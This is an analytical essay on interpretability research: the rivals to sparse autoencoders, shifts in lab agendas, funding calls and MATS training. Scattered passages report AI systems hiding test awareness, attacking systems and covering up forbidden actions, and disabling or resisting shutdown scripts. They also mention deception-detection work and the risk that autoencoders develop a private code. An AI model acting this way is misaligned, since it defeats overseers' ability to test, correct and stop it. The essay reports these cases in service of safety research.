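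The team, from the University of Florida, tested one matrix in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen3-8B. A language model asked to spot the odd one out among five examples succeeded 62% of the time with ASPD's pieces of Gemma 2 2B, but 20% of the time, no better than chance, with VPD's. The makers of a competing method ran this test, and VPD is hard to tune, but the result suggests that success on a 67-million-parameter model may not carry over easily to larger ones.

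ASPD omits VPD's test of removing pieces in any combination, because Cao and colleagues found that the test had mixed or negative effects. ASPD therefore lacks what protected VPD against splitting. Cao and colleagues also show that an ordinary transcoder is a special case of their framework. ASPD is perhaps best seen as a cross between a dictionary and a parameter decomposition, and it may share some of a dictionary's faults.

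Under the earlier cost assumptions, training on the Qwen3-8B matrix would cost less than $100. Covering all 252 matrices in the model's layers would cost about $4,500, which a university could afford. Nobody knows whether the result would be any good, because small errors at each matrix could add up across the model.

### The return to neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs, and presents a method for tracing circuits through the neurons. The work came from Transluce, a non-profit research lab.

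The idea drew much more attention in October, when Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped produce that evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car concept this way for later layers to recover. Cammarata now argues that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit that could serve as evidence for this kind of storage.

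InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture and weak tools. With later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things.

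Cammarata attributes most of the remaining puzzling neurons to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually starts responding to related inputs. One language-model neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

Cammarata gives preliminary figures for one language model, Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as one job. By contrast, the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored zero out of 14 for interpretability.

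The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests three parts of the case on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The first test measured how many neurons the model needs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts (the blocks of neurons selected for each token) raised the loss by 2.9%.

A small rise in loss, such as 2.9%, can represent a lot of training. In the VPD experiments, a 4.8% rise returned the small model's loss to its level 27% of the way through training. The two models are too different to convert one figure into the other, but the comparison suggests that the weak activations contribute more than one might infer from the percentage.

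Next, Tigges and colleagues traced how earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later ones use its output, and grouped the results into modes, or kinds of use. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, substituting values predicted from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

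The 95% test is fairly easy because it uses random text for comparison. A neuron for baseball might get the description "sports", which would separate its passages from most random ones even though it is too broad. The judge will also raise many false alarms for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires strongly on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, there will be about 50 false alarms for every correct detection. Repairing damage and writing new text are stronger tests because a vague description would not be enough to pass them.

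### Objections to the neuron results

Heimersheim accepts that many neurons are easier to interpret than researchers thought, but doubts that neurons are enough to understand language models. These models seem to perform more separate computations, including fact look-ups, than they have neurons, which would rule out a separate neuron for each computation. Heimersheim also points out that some of Cammarata's tests shrink a layer to ten neurons, although superposition is expected to work well only with large numbers of neurons. Its absence from such a small layer is therefore weak evidence about language models.

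Before the November paper, Heimersheim also warned that looking at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can lead to a plausible but incomplete account of what it does. The paper partly addresses this by measuring the effect of weak activations and testing descriptions on new text. It does not settle whether the model performs more computations than it has neurons.

The result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also looks less striking next to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In four families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, the share of neurons needed fell with size, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed 21.5%, compared with 37.9% for the smallest. Because the largest model has so many more neurons, it needed about twenty times as many per token.

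Gemma 3 27B has 21,504 neurons in each of its 62 layers, so 21.5% is nearly 290,000 neurons for a single token. SAEs with 100 active latents at each layer would use 6,200 latents. The neurons preserve the model's behaviour much better than SAEs usually do, but a person could not read through 290,000 of them. Using neurons avoids training a dictionary, but some of the difficulty then lies in selecting and summarising the neurons that matter.

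testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the results would hold on unusual text, such as jailbreaks, gibberish or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This is a reasonable concern for safety work, since a description that fits ordinary text is least useful when the model does something new.

Two late-November posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which is separate from Goodfire, also support the neuron approach. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, which links two inputs that seem unrelated.

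In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, as expected on Heimersheim's view. But those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether neurons are useful. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. On detection, neurons therefore have much the same weakness as SAEs, but they need no extra training.

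Describing neurons can still be expensive. If an AI agent spent 50 cents on each of Gemma 3 27B's 1.3 million neurons, the total would be over $650,000, about five times the estimated GPU cost of the first Gemma Scope suite. The simpler pipeline that Paulo and colleagues used to label latents would cost less than $300 for the same neurons at their rate. Researchers can also wait and describe only the neurons in a circuit they care about. But it makes sense to produce careful descriptions of a whole model once and share them, so a few producers could end up supplying the reference labels for neurons, as they have supplied dictionaries.

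### Sparse networks and tools that read out activations

OpenAI researchers trained weight-sparse transformers, new models with most of their weights fixed at zero, rather than decomposing an existing model. Each neuron has few connections, which makes the circuits easier to follow. Neuronpedia hosts the release. This approach requires training a new model, and an explanation of that model may not apply to the ones people use. Heimersheim considers such networks useful for testing other methods because the correct answers are known.

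Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn activations into sentences. One copy of a language model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. An SAE has the same overall structure but uses a sparse list of latents instead of a paragraph of text.

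*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents with this tool did better than the baselines on a test that involved investigating a deliberately misaligned model. But good reconstruction only shows that the text carries information about the activation. The two copies could come to use some phrases as a private code, and a sentence could then help rebuild the activation while misleading a human reader.

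The Jacobian lens is simpler. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages this table over many texts, then multiplies a layer's activations by the resulting fixed matrix to score each possible output word. Shone and Dunlap use this lens to read what neurons contribute. Because the lens relies on an average, it can miss effects that depend on context. If a direction promotes "Paris" in half of all texts and suppresses it equally in the other half, the lens shows no effect.

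Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens show what an activation contains or promotes, but they do not decompose a network into parts that together perform its computation. They are alternatives to dictionaries for tasks such as auditing, and an auditor may not need anything more. They are less useful for learning how the model arrived at an answer.

### Whether the rivals are starved

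| Method | What it does | Largest model reached | Main cost | Released | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APD and SPD | Split weights | Toy networks; SPD also one layer of GPT-2 Small | Memory for APD; tuning and stability for SPD | Code | Apollo Research, then Goodfire |
| VPD | Splits weights | 67 million parameters, nearly whole model | Importance network and search for damaging removals | Code and trained decomposition | Goodfire and MATS |
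| ASPD | Splits weights | Qwen3-8B, one matrix | Training for each matrix | Code | University of Florida |
| Neurons | Use the model's own parts | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in the detailed tests | Descriptions by AI agents | Neuron atlas and labels | Goodfire, Transluce, Anthropic Fellows |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Build a network with simpler parts | Specially trained models | Training a new model | Hosted on Neuronpedia | OpenAI |
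| Natural language autoencoders | Read out activations | Claude; Llama 3.3 70B among open models | Training two model copies | Code and trained models | Anthropic |
| Jacobian lens | Reads out activations | At least Llama 3.1 8B | Averaging gradients over text | Hosted on Neuronpedia | Used by Anthropic Fellows |

The open models for natural language autoencoders come from a list in the Hacker News discussion of *Natural Language Autoencoders*.

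Parameter decomposition best fits the claim that other methods were starved of resources. It took 15 months to get from toy networks to a 67-million-parameter model, whereas SAEs went from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet in under a year. The APD paper had five authors and the VPD paper had eight, while Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 people around the time it was scaling up SAEs.

But VPD also has to solve a harder problem, since every piece must survive removals across a whole network. The final run cost about $200, so GPU time cannot have been the main obstacle at the size VPD has reached. More researchers might have made faster progress on the search and the importance predictions, so a shortage of people is a more plausible obstacle than a shortage of compute.

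Much of the field seems to have turned from neurons to learned features mainly because neurons looked too tangled to study. Both Cammarata and Tigges et al. give this reason. Free dictionaries may have reinforced that choice, but they did not cause it. The AI agents that now test neuron descriptions were also much weaker in 2023. Once researchers reconsidered neurons, the work spread quickly, and in November 2026 Neuronpedia announced a release covering 8.6 million neurons in nine models.

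Spending on dictionary research has also helped competing methods, because skills and code transfer fairly easily from one method to another. APD and ASPD both choose active components with BatchTopK, a technique from SAE research. Bussmann, who worked on the experiments that moved latents between SAEs, trained the transcoders for the VPD comparison.

The people and organisations are much less diverse than the methods. Four of VPD's eight authors worked at Goodfire, three were at the mentorship programme MATS, and one was independent with a grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Goodfire also employs Cammarata and published the paper by Tigges and colleagues, so a change in Goodfire's plans or ownership could slow work on both parameter decomposition and neurons. The neuron work would recover more easily, because Transluce and the Anthropic Fellows already study neurons and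 anyone with an open-weight model can do the same. Parameter decomposition has fewer experienced researchers outside Goodfire, although the Florida project shows that a university can build its own version from published work.

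## What the labs' research plans say

Between March 2025 and December 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic shifted their interpretability teams away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In 2026, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which does much of the work on alternatives to dictionaries. The labs' stated reasons suggest that a few organisations set much of the field's agenda, but also that they can drop a method after spending heavily on it.

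### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, then made SAE research a lower priority, partly because its results with SAE probes were disappointing. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site, dates this to March 2025. Eight members of the team explained the change more fully that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

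The researchers had adopted SAEs as a possible way to turn any activation into something a person could read. Six months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, they had learned little about whether this was possible, which they blame on their choice of measure. They had worked on lowering reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but could not say what a lower error would make possible if it remained well above zero. The error also showed no sign of disappearing, because larger dictionaries kept revealing new concepts in what smaller ones had failed to reconstruct.

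Nanda and colleagues learned more from tests on specific tasks. Besides the probe results, they found that SAEs did poorly at removing knowledge from a model but better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has facts about. They concluded that SAEs are useful for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it. They expect much the same of transcoders and crosscoders.

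One of their main examples came from Anthropic. In alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When a team led by Jack Lindsey derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this simple method, although researchers had hoped that dictionaries would supply cleaner directions for such concepts.

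Nanda and colleagues wrote that the SAE "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment". Their team is the main supplier of free dictionaries, so this is fairly strong support for the view that the field had put too much into them. The team recommends starting with simple tools, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new methods only when those fail, rather than moving the effort to a different decomposition. It calls the complete reverse-engineering of networks "one bet among several" and finds it hard to tell whether too many people work on it. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead.

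The team also asked other researchers, in universities and companies, to adopt its approach. If they did, this might hold back the alternatives to dictionaries more than dictionaries. Nanda and colleagues hold projects on toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small to a higher standard, because the findings may not apply to frontier models. They also suggest checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress, though they allow longer for work such as new architectures. Researchers who applied these rules strictly would probably have dropped parameter decomposition, which took more than a year to reach even a small complete language model.

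Critics made a broader version of this objection. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before inventing them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that task scores select for work that beats the baselines, whether or not it produces understanding. Nanda and colleagues partly agree. They want some of the field to follow its curiosity, though the team disagrees about how much. But they expect such work to be over-represented anyway, because many researchers find it the most appealing.

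A long-standing sceptic of interpretability also called the approach "so dominant for years" and blamed the community's reverence for its leading figures. This is weak evidence on whether dictionaries dominated within the field, because the sceptic had an old position to defend and was complaining about mechanistic interpretability in general.

### A new suite from the same team

Later that month, the team released Gemma Scope 2. Five of the six people who wrote its technical paper had also signed the December post. The suite needed nearly five times as much storage for activations as the first Gemma Scope, so the team was still devoting large resources to making SAEs after lowering the priority of SAE research. A lab's stated priorities are therefore a poor guide to how it divides its compute, and probably its staff.

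The release and the post are compatible if the team now sees dictionaries as tools to supply rather than a method to improve. McDougall and colleagues largely kept the first suite's training procedure. Several additions came from outside Google. Anthropic had introduced crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, and Braun and Karvonen had developed the extra training step that the team applied to a few dictionaries to help preserve the model's predictions. The team also partly addressed the random-seed problem by including dictionaries trained from additional seeds at four layers of each model, though only for one combination of size and sparsity.

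McDougall and colleagues say they made the release partly in response to a surge of work with SAEs, and that the research people had done with their first suite encouraged them to make another. This is a feedback loop in which free dictionaries lead to papers and the papers justify more free dictionaries, even when the makers doubt that the method deserves so much of the field's effort.

The advice to try simple methods first can strengthen the loop because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, what counts as simple depends on what a researcher already has. They say that anyone with trained cross-layer transcoders, and an easy way to draw circuit diagrams from them, should treat the diagrams as a standard tool. A researcher studying Gemma 3 can load a dictionary with one command, but would have to invent much of the method for a complete parameter decomposition of the same model. The advice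 therefore favours whatever is ready to use, which at present means dictionaries and the model's own neurons.

### Anthropic's slower move

Anthropic stayed with dictionaries for longer than DeepMind. In October 2025, seven months after DeepMind's decision, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* listed a note on how to initialise dictionaries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier written an essay that called working out how models operate a task of "overriding importance".

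A month later, in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used dictionary features to help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who say they intend harm. The model answered all 129 multiple-choice questions correctly when they were asked alone, but only 48.1% when the researchers added a harmful intention to each. Suppressing a single feature related to refusal raised accuracy to 93%.

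During 2026, the team shifted much of its published work to other tools. In May it published its natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes their use in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The paper's corresponding author, Subhash Kantamneni, had led the 2025 study that found little advantage in SAE probes.

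The team's October 2026 research update had a single item, on the Jacobian lens. The original lens gives equal weight to every position in the texts it averages over, although some contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and learns how much weight to give each one. The learned weights mostly remove the clusters that give poor results. Two October updates are weak evidence of a change in direction, but Anthropic confirmed the change soon afterwards.

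Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research it expected to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

Lindsey mainly cites urgency. Models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs and written reasoning may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know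 what the model was "thinking" at the time. The team also wants to predict how training will affect the alignment of future models.

A Chinese commentary on the update, Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), attributes the change partly to a growing recognition that fully reverse-engineering a large network may be infeasible in the short term, because features interfere with one another and many mechanisms can contribute to one behaviour. This explanation is closer to DeepMind's reasoning, though DeepMind's team could cite specific test results.

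Anthropic still uses dictionaries. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its methods, it trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, a far newer model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The SAE's latents have labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Sina also reports that AI agents have made early progress in locating the model components behind some alignment problems. That work still needs some way of dividing a model into components. Outsiders can see that dictionaries are no longer central, but only Anthropic knows how many people and GPUs it assigns to each approach.

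The new agenda may also concentrate access further, because monitoring Claude's activations requires Claude's weights. Lack of access has limited even DeepMind's research. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. When another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even then, the DeepMind team could not properly investigate because those models are closed.

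Anthropic shares some of its newer tools. It has released natural language autoencoders for popular open models, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey published their lenses with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Outside researchers can therefore adopt the labs' next method as easily as they adopted dictionaries, often on the same website.

### Goodfire between two competitors

If the largest labs do less to decompose networks, more of that work will depend on Goodfire. The Longterm Wiki reports that Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 and was valued at $1.25 billion by February 2026. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for at least four times that valuation (*OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*).

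The talks took place as OpenAI staff tried to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches over the summer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke with Goodfire several times. The Information reported in a companion article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher. A sale would have made Goodfire, which Anthropic had helped to fund, part of one of Anthropic's main competitors.

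OpenAI announced a much narrower arrangement in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it named Goodfire, Apollo Research, Transluce and METR as outside organisations that would assess its work from within. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Goodfire, Apollo and Transluce have all worked on alternatives to dictionaries. The agreements are for assessment rather than research on new methods, so they could take researchers' time away from such research. The agreements could also let researchers learn which methods are useful on a closed frontier model, if the scope allows.

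If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, Goodfire might have gained compute and access to OpenAI's models, but OpenAI, which never released its GPT-4 feature dictionary, would have controlled what Goodfire published. Having several interpretability methods offers less protection when one company owns the leading work on most of them.

### Whether the labs move together

DeepMind had published more dictionaries than anyone else, yet it turned against further SAE research within a year of releasing its first suite. If spending on dictionaries had locked labs into the method, DeepMind should have been among the last to lose interest. Its change of direction is good evidence that producers can change their minds when results disappoint them. It is weaker evidence about the people who use their dictionaries, who may lack the compute or engineers to switch.

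But even if labs are free to change methods, the field can stay narrow if they all change together. Suppose three labs each choose one of three methods. If they choose independently and at random, no lab chooses a given method about 30% of the time. If two labs always copy the third, that rises to two-thirds of the time. Over many rounds, each method gets about a third of the effort in both cases. A long history of changing methods can therefore look diverse even if the labs nearly always all used the same method at the same time.

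The labs influence one another. DeepMind's 2024 work on SAEs followed Anthropic's, and its second suite used Anthropic's multi-layer designs. Nanda's talk on the pragmatic approach, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), used Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its first example. At least five Anthropic researchers, including Lindsey, commented on drafts of the DeepMind post.

People also move between the organisations. When Sharkey and colleagues set out the field's open problems in January 2025, Sharkey, Bushnaq and Bilal Chughtai were at Apollo Research. By the end of the year, Sharkey and Bushnaq were at Goodfire and Chughtai was writing as part of DeepMind's team.

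Some of the agreement may come from teams responding sensibly to the same problem, rather than from imitation. Both labs point to new kinds of misbehaviour in more capable models, and OpenAI approached Goodfire after incidents of its own.

The labs have also ended up with different tools. DeepMind recommends whatever simple method works, while Anthropic has developed text descriptions of activations and the Jacobian lens. OpenAI has trained weight-sparse models, and Goodfire has gone further into decomposition. Lindsey's team and DeepMind's moved in the most similar direction, but they work differently. In late 2025, the five people on Lindsey's team would try features, probes and steering on a puzzling behaviour until they understood it. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey found objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not much help during the research. DeepMind's team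 gives such tasks a larger role throughout.

The evidence therefore fits the labs changing their goals in similar ways better than it fits them adopting the same new method. They have partly replaced dictionaries with several tools rather than one, so a single method is less likely to dominate again. The greater risk is to methods that need years of work before they are useful, because DeepMind and Anthropic have both become less willing to wait for them.

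The history of research on neurons shows why that matters. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap still wrote that few interpretability tools were built on neurons. If Cammarata is right that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, many teams made the same mistake for years because they relied on the same few examples. Finding the mistake took many months of work on neurons, including those of an old image model. That work would have been hard to justify under a rule that research must help safety within 18 months.

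## What funding and mentorship records show

Funders and mentorship programmes outside the labs could support methods the labs neglect, or further spread the method the labs favour. The main calls for proposals since 2025 showed little preference for dictionaries, and in one of the largest the funder asked for alternatives to them. Mentorship probably did more to spread SAEs, because MATS, the best-documented programme, picks its mentors first and lets them select trainees for their own projects. Few of the records include counts of projects by method, so much of the evidence comes from dates and individual careers.

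### What funders asked for

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research in 21 areas (*Request for Proposals*, 2025). Seven of these areas concerned model transparency. In one of the seven, on finding the features that a network represents, the funder sought work focused on "diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders, currently the most widely studied approach".

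A longer guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), required applicants in this area to name the weakness of dictionary learning they would tackle. The funder preferred substantial departures to small changes that raise a standard score. Suggested projects included looking for features that are not directions, looking for features that are active on most inputs, and splitting a model's weights. A major funder was therefore inviting work on parameter decomposition within months of the first APD paper.

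Some of the call's other terms were less helpful to rival methods. Open Philanthropy starred eight favourite areas, but only one of the seven on transparency, the practical use of existing techniques. It set a high bar for new architectures that are easier to interpret, which would include OpenAI's weight-sparse models. It also wanted applicants to test new techniques on SAEBench where suitable. A method that splits weights has no latents of the usual kind for SAEBench to score, so its developers would have to devise their own tests and persuade reviewers to trust them.

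The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a broader approach with its Alignment Project. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants, chosen from more than 800 applications, and put total funding at £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, and Anthropic also backed the project.

UK AISI's *Interpretability* describes the project's interests mostly as problems to solve, such as detecting lies and finding the situations in which a model would misbehave. It lists SAEs under methods for future models, where AISI wants more efficient training and solutions to known flaws, such as latents with "holes" that fail to fire on some examples of their concept. AISI suggests no work on neurons or parameter decomposition, though it welcomes ideas not on its lists.

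The labs have some influence here beyond their donations. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* refers applicants who want more ideas to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research. But the three grants that AISI describes in detail have little to do with the labs' interpretability work. They went to the non-profit LawZero for a new kind of AI system, to economists who study incentives, and to Stanford researchers who want to make training more predictable. AISI picked these three to illustrate the range of the portfolio, so we can't tell from them how many of the 60 projects involve dictionaries. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects in the same programme that draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics.

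Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, ran two relevant calls for proposals in 2026. *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences* addresses a single problem, how to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in language models. Applicants could use almost any technique, but the funder wanted tools that beat methods with no access to the weights. It ruled out research on SAE training objectives unless it tested whether they improve monitoring or steering. The other call, from the funder's programme on the science of trustworthy AI, has three broad aims and favours no method.

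| Call | Size of each grant | Method or problem | Would it cover a dictionary suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | $50,000 to $5 million | Both: many problems, and alternatives to SAEs | Large grants could, but a standard suite would fit poorly |
| UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million | Mostly problems, with some SAE topics | Large grants could, and cheaper SAE training is in scope |
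| *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*, 2026 | $300,000 to $1 million | A problem: deception | Yes, if the project tests it on deception |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI, 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million | Neither: three broad aims | Yes, if it serves one of the aims |

By the earlier estimates, even the smallest of these grants would cover one SAE for each layer of Gemma 3 27B. A grant of $1 million could pay for something like the first Gemma Scope, including a few engineers for a year, as long as the team did not rent storage for petabytes of activations. The same grant would also cover the estimated cost of VPD on Gemma 3 27B. The size of the grants therefore does not favour dictionaries over parameter decomposition, and their conditions matter more.

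Those conditions have moved in the same direction as the labs' plans. Schmidt Sciences' interpretability pilot would exclude a proposal to improve parameter decomposition on toy networks, as it would a new SAE objective, because neither has an immediate use against deception. The pilot is open to universities, national laboratories, institutes and non-profits, but not to companies such as Goodfire, where most work on parameter decomposition is done. Schmidt Sciences also plans a competition in which some teams build deceptive models and others try to catch them without knowing the answers in advance. The competition would be a fair test of methods that are ready to use, but would do little to support methods that still need development.

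Public money can also pay for model access that isn't tied to one method. The US National Science Foundation has given about $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by David Bau at Northeastern University. It runs large open-weight models on shared machines and lets researchers read and change their activations remotely. A researcher could use it to train a probe, test neurons or collect activations to train a dictionary. It reduces the cost of running the model but does not supply the GPUs for training a full suite of dictionaries.

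The funding record has a gap during the rise of SAEs in 2023 and 2024, so it cannot show whether grants paid for that rise. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists $16.6 million of grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, including interpretability money for Bau and for researchers at Princeton, Stanford, Toronto and elsewhere. These grants came before *Towards Monosemanticity* made SAEs popular, and the funding calls in the table came after. The records do show that by early 2025 a leading funder thought SAEs already had enough attention.

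### Who trains new researchers, and in what

MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. According to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, a fifth of that cohort's final projects involved mechanistic interpretability. Drew, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that interpretability featured in 52% of the next cohort's closing talks, and mechanistic interpretability in 37%. They thought the share for mechanistic interpretability was too high and planned to reduce it. They were aware that MATS, with about 60 scholars in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, could unintentionally steer the whole field.

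In the comments on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the MATS team said 44% of scholars' research that winter was on interpretability and that its target for summer 2024 was 35%. The share of mentors working on mechanistic interpretability fell less clearly. One commenter counted about 8 of 23 in the winter and 11 of 39 in the summer, a drop from 35% to 28%.

The same comments make it possible to estimate how many scholars had a mentor at one of the large labs. Mentors rated each scholar's commitment to reducing AI risk. Of the 85% who scored 6 or more out of 10, 27% had a lab mentor, and of the rest, 63% did. The overall share is

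0.85 × 27% + 0.15 × 63% ≈ 32%

The labs' share was about a third, but their influence within interpretability was probably greater. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, took 10 of the 63 scholars.

Nanda's month-long training phase is also the best evidence of what MATS taught. Its core techniques included SAEs, and its reading list included *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. Thirty people started as candidates for a place and others audited, so the course reached many more people than the research phase did. The teaching was partly critical, since one discussion topic was whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all. Separately, some scholars organised a workshop around Neuronpedia.

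The ARENA course trains engineers for AI safety work and publishes its exercises for free. It teaches students to use SAEs with SAELens and Neuronpedia, and also covers probes, steering and circuit-finding in small models. McDougall wrote much of the course and later led the work on Gemma Scope 2. Students who finish the exercises know how to load a published dictionary, and few other decompositions have teaching material this polished.

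MATS was much bigger by summer 2026. MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants, compared with 429 for early 2024, and MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The programme page groups places into seven broad tracks, such as empirical research and policy, so it gives no interpretability share to compare with the 44%. The same mentors' descriptions of their work can be compared, however, and the current descriptions of two DeepMind streams do not mention dictionaries. Nanda's stream now uses "whatever is the right tool for the job", including simply reading a model's written reasoning. MATS's *Arthur Conmy* lists interests in reasoning models, strange behaviour in ordinary models, and models deliberately trained to misbehave.

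The labs still have a large presence in the programme. Many fellows join a shared "megastream", which starts with a session run by Anthropic where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood and other organisations pitch projects. Fellows can also pitch their own ideas, but a researcher who pitches a project usually becomes its main mentor. The non-profit Alignment Research Center offers an alternative, taking fellows with a strong mathematical background to work on its own theoretical approach to explaining networks.

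Compute is no longer much of an obstacle for trainees. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* offers each fellow $12,000 of compute, and MATS offers $24,000 for winter 2027. With efficient code, the smaller budget would pay for one SAE per layer of Gemma 3 27B, and the larger one would leave room for mistakes. Either budget would cover VPD's final run many times over. But ten or twelve weeks is a short time to build SAEs or VPD from scratch, so ready-made tools would keep an advantage even if trainees had more compute.

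### Where the trainees go

*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* says that about 80% of MATS alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded startups in the field. The startups include Apollo Research, where parameter decomposition began, and Timaeus, which studies how parts of a model respond to small changes in its training data. A programme that leaned towards mechanistic interpretability therefore also helped create organisations that develop rival methods.

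These career figures provide little information about methods, and some come from alumni who chose to reply. MATS received 123 responses to a survey in 2025, and warns that they overrepresent engaged and successful people. In a separate survey before the early-2024 career fair, scholars most wanted to see Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI there, but only 23 scholars answered. One commenter suspected that some people want to join a lab because they like its research, while others take up that research because they want to join the lab.

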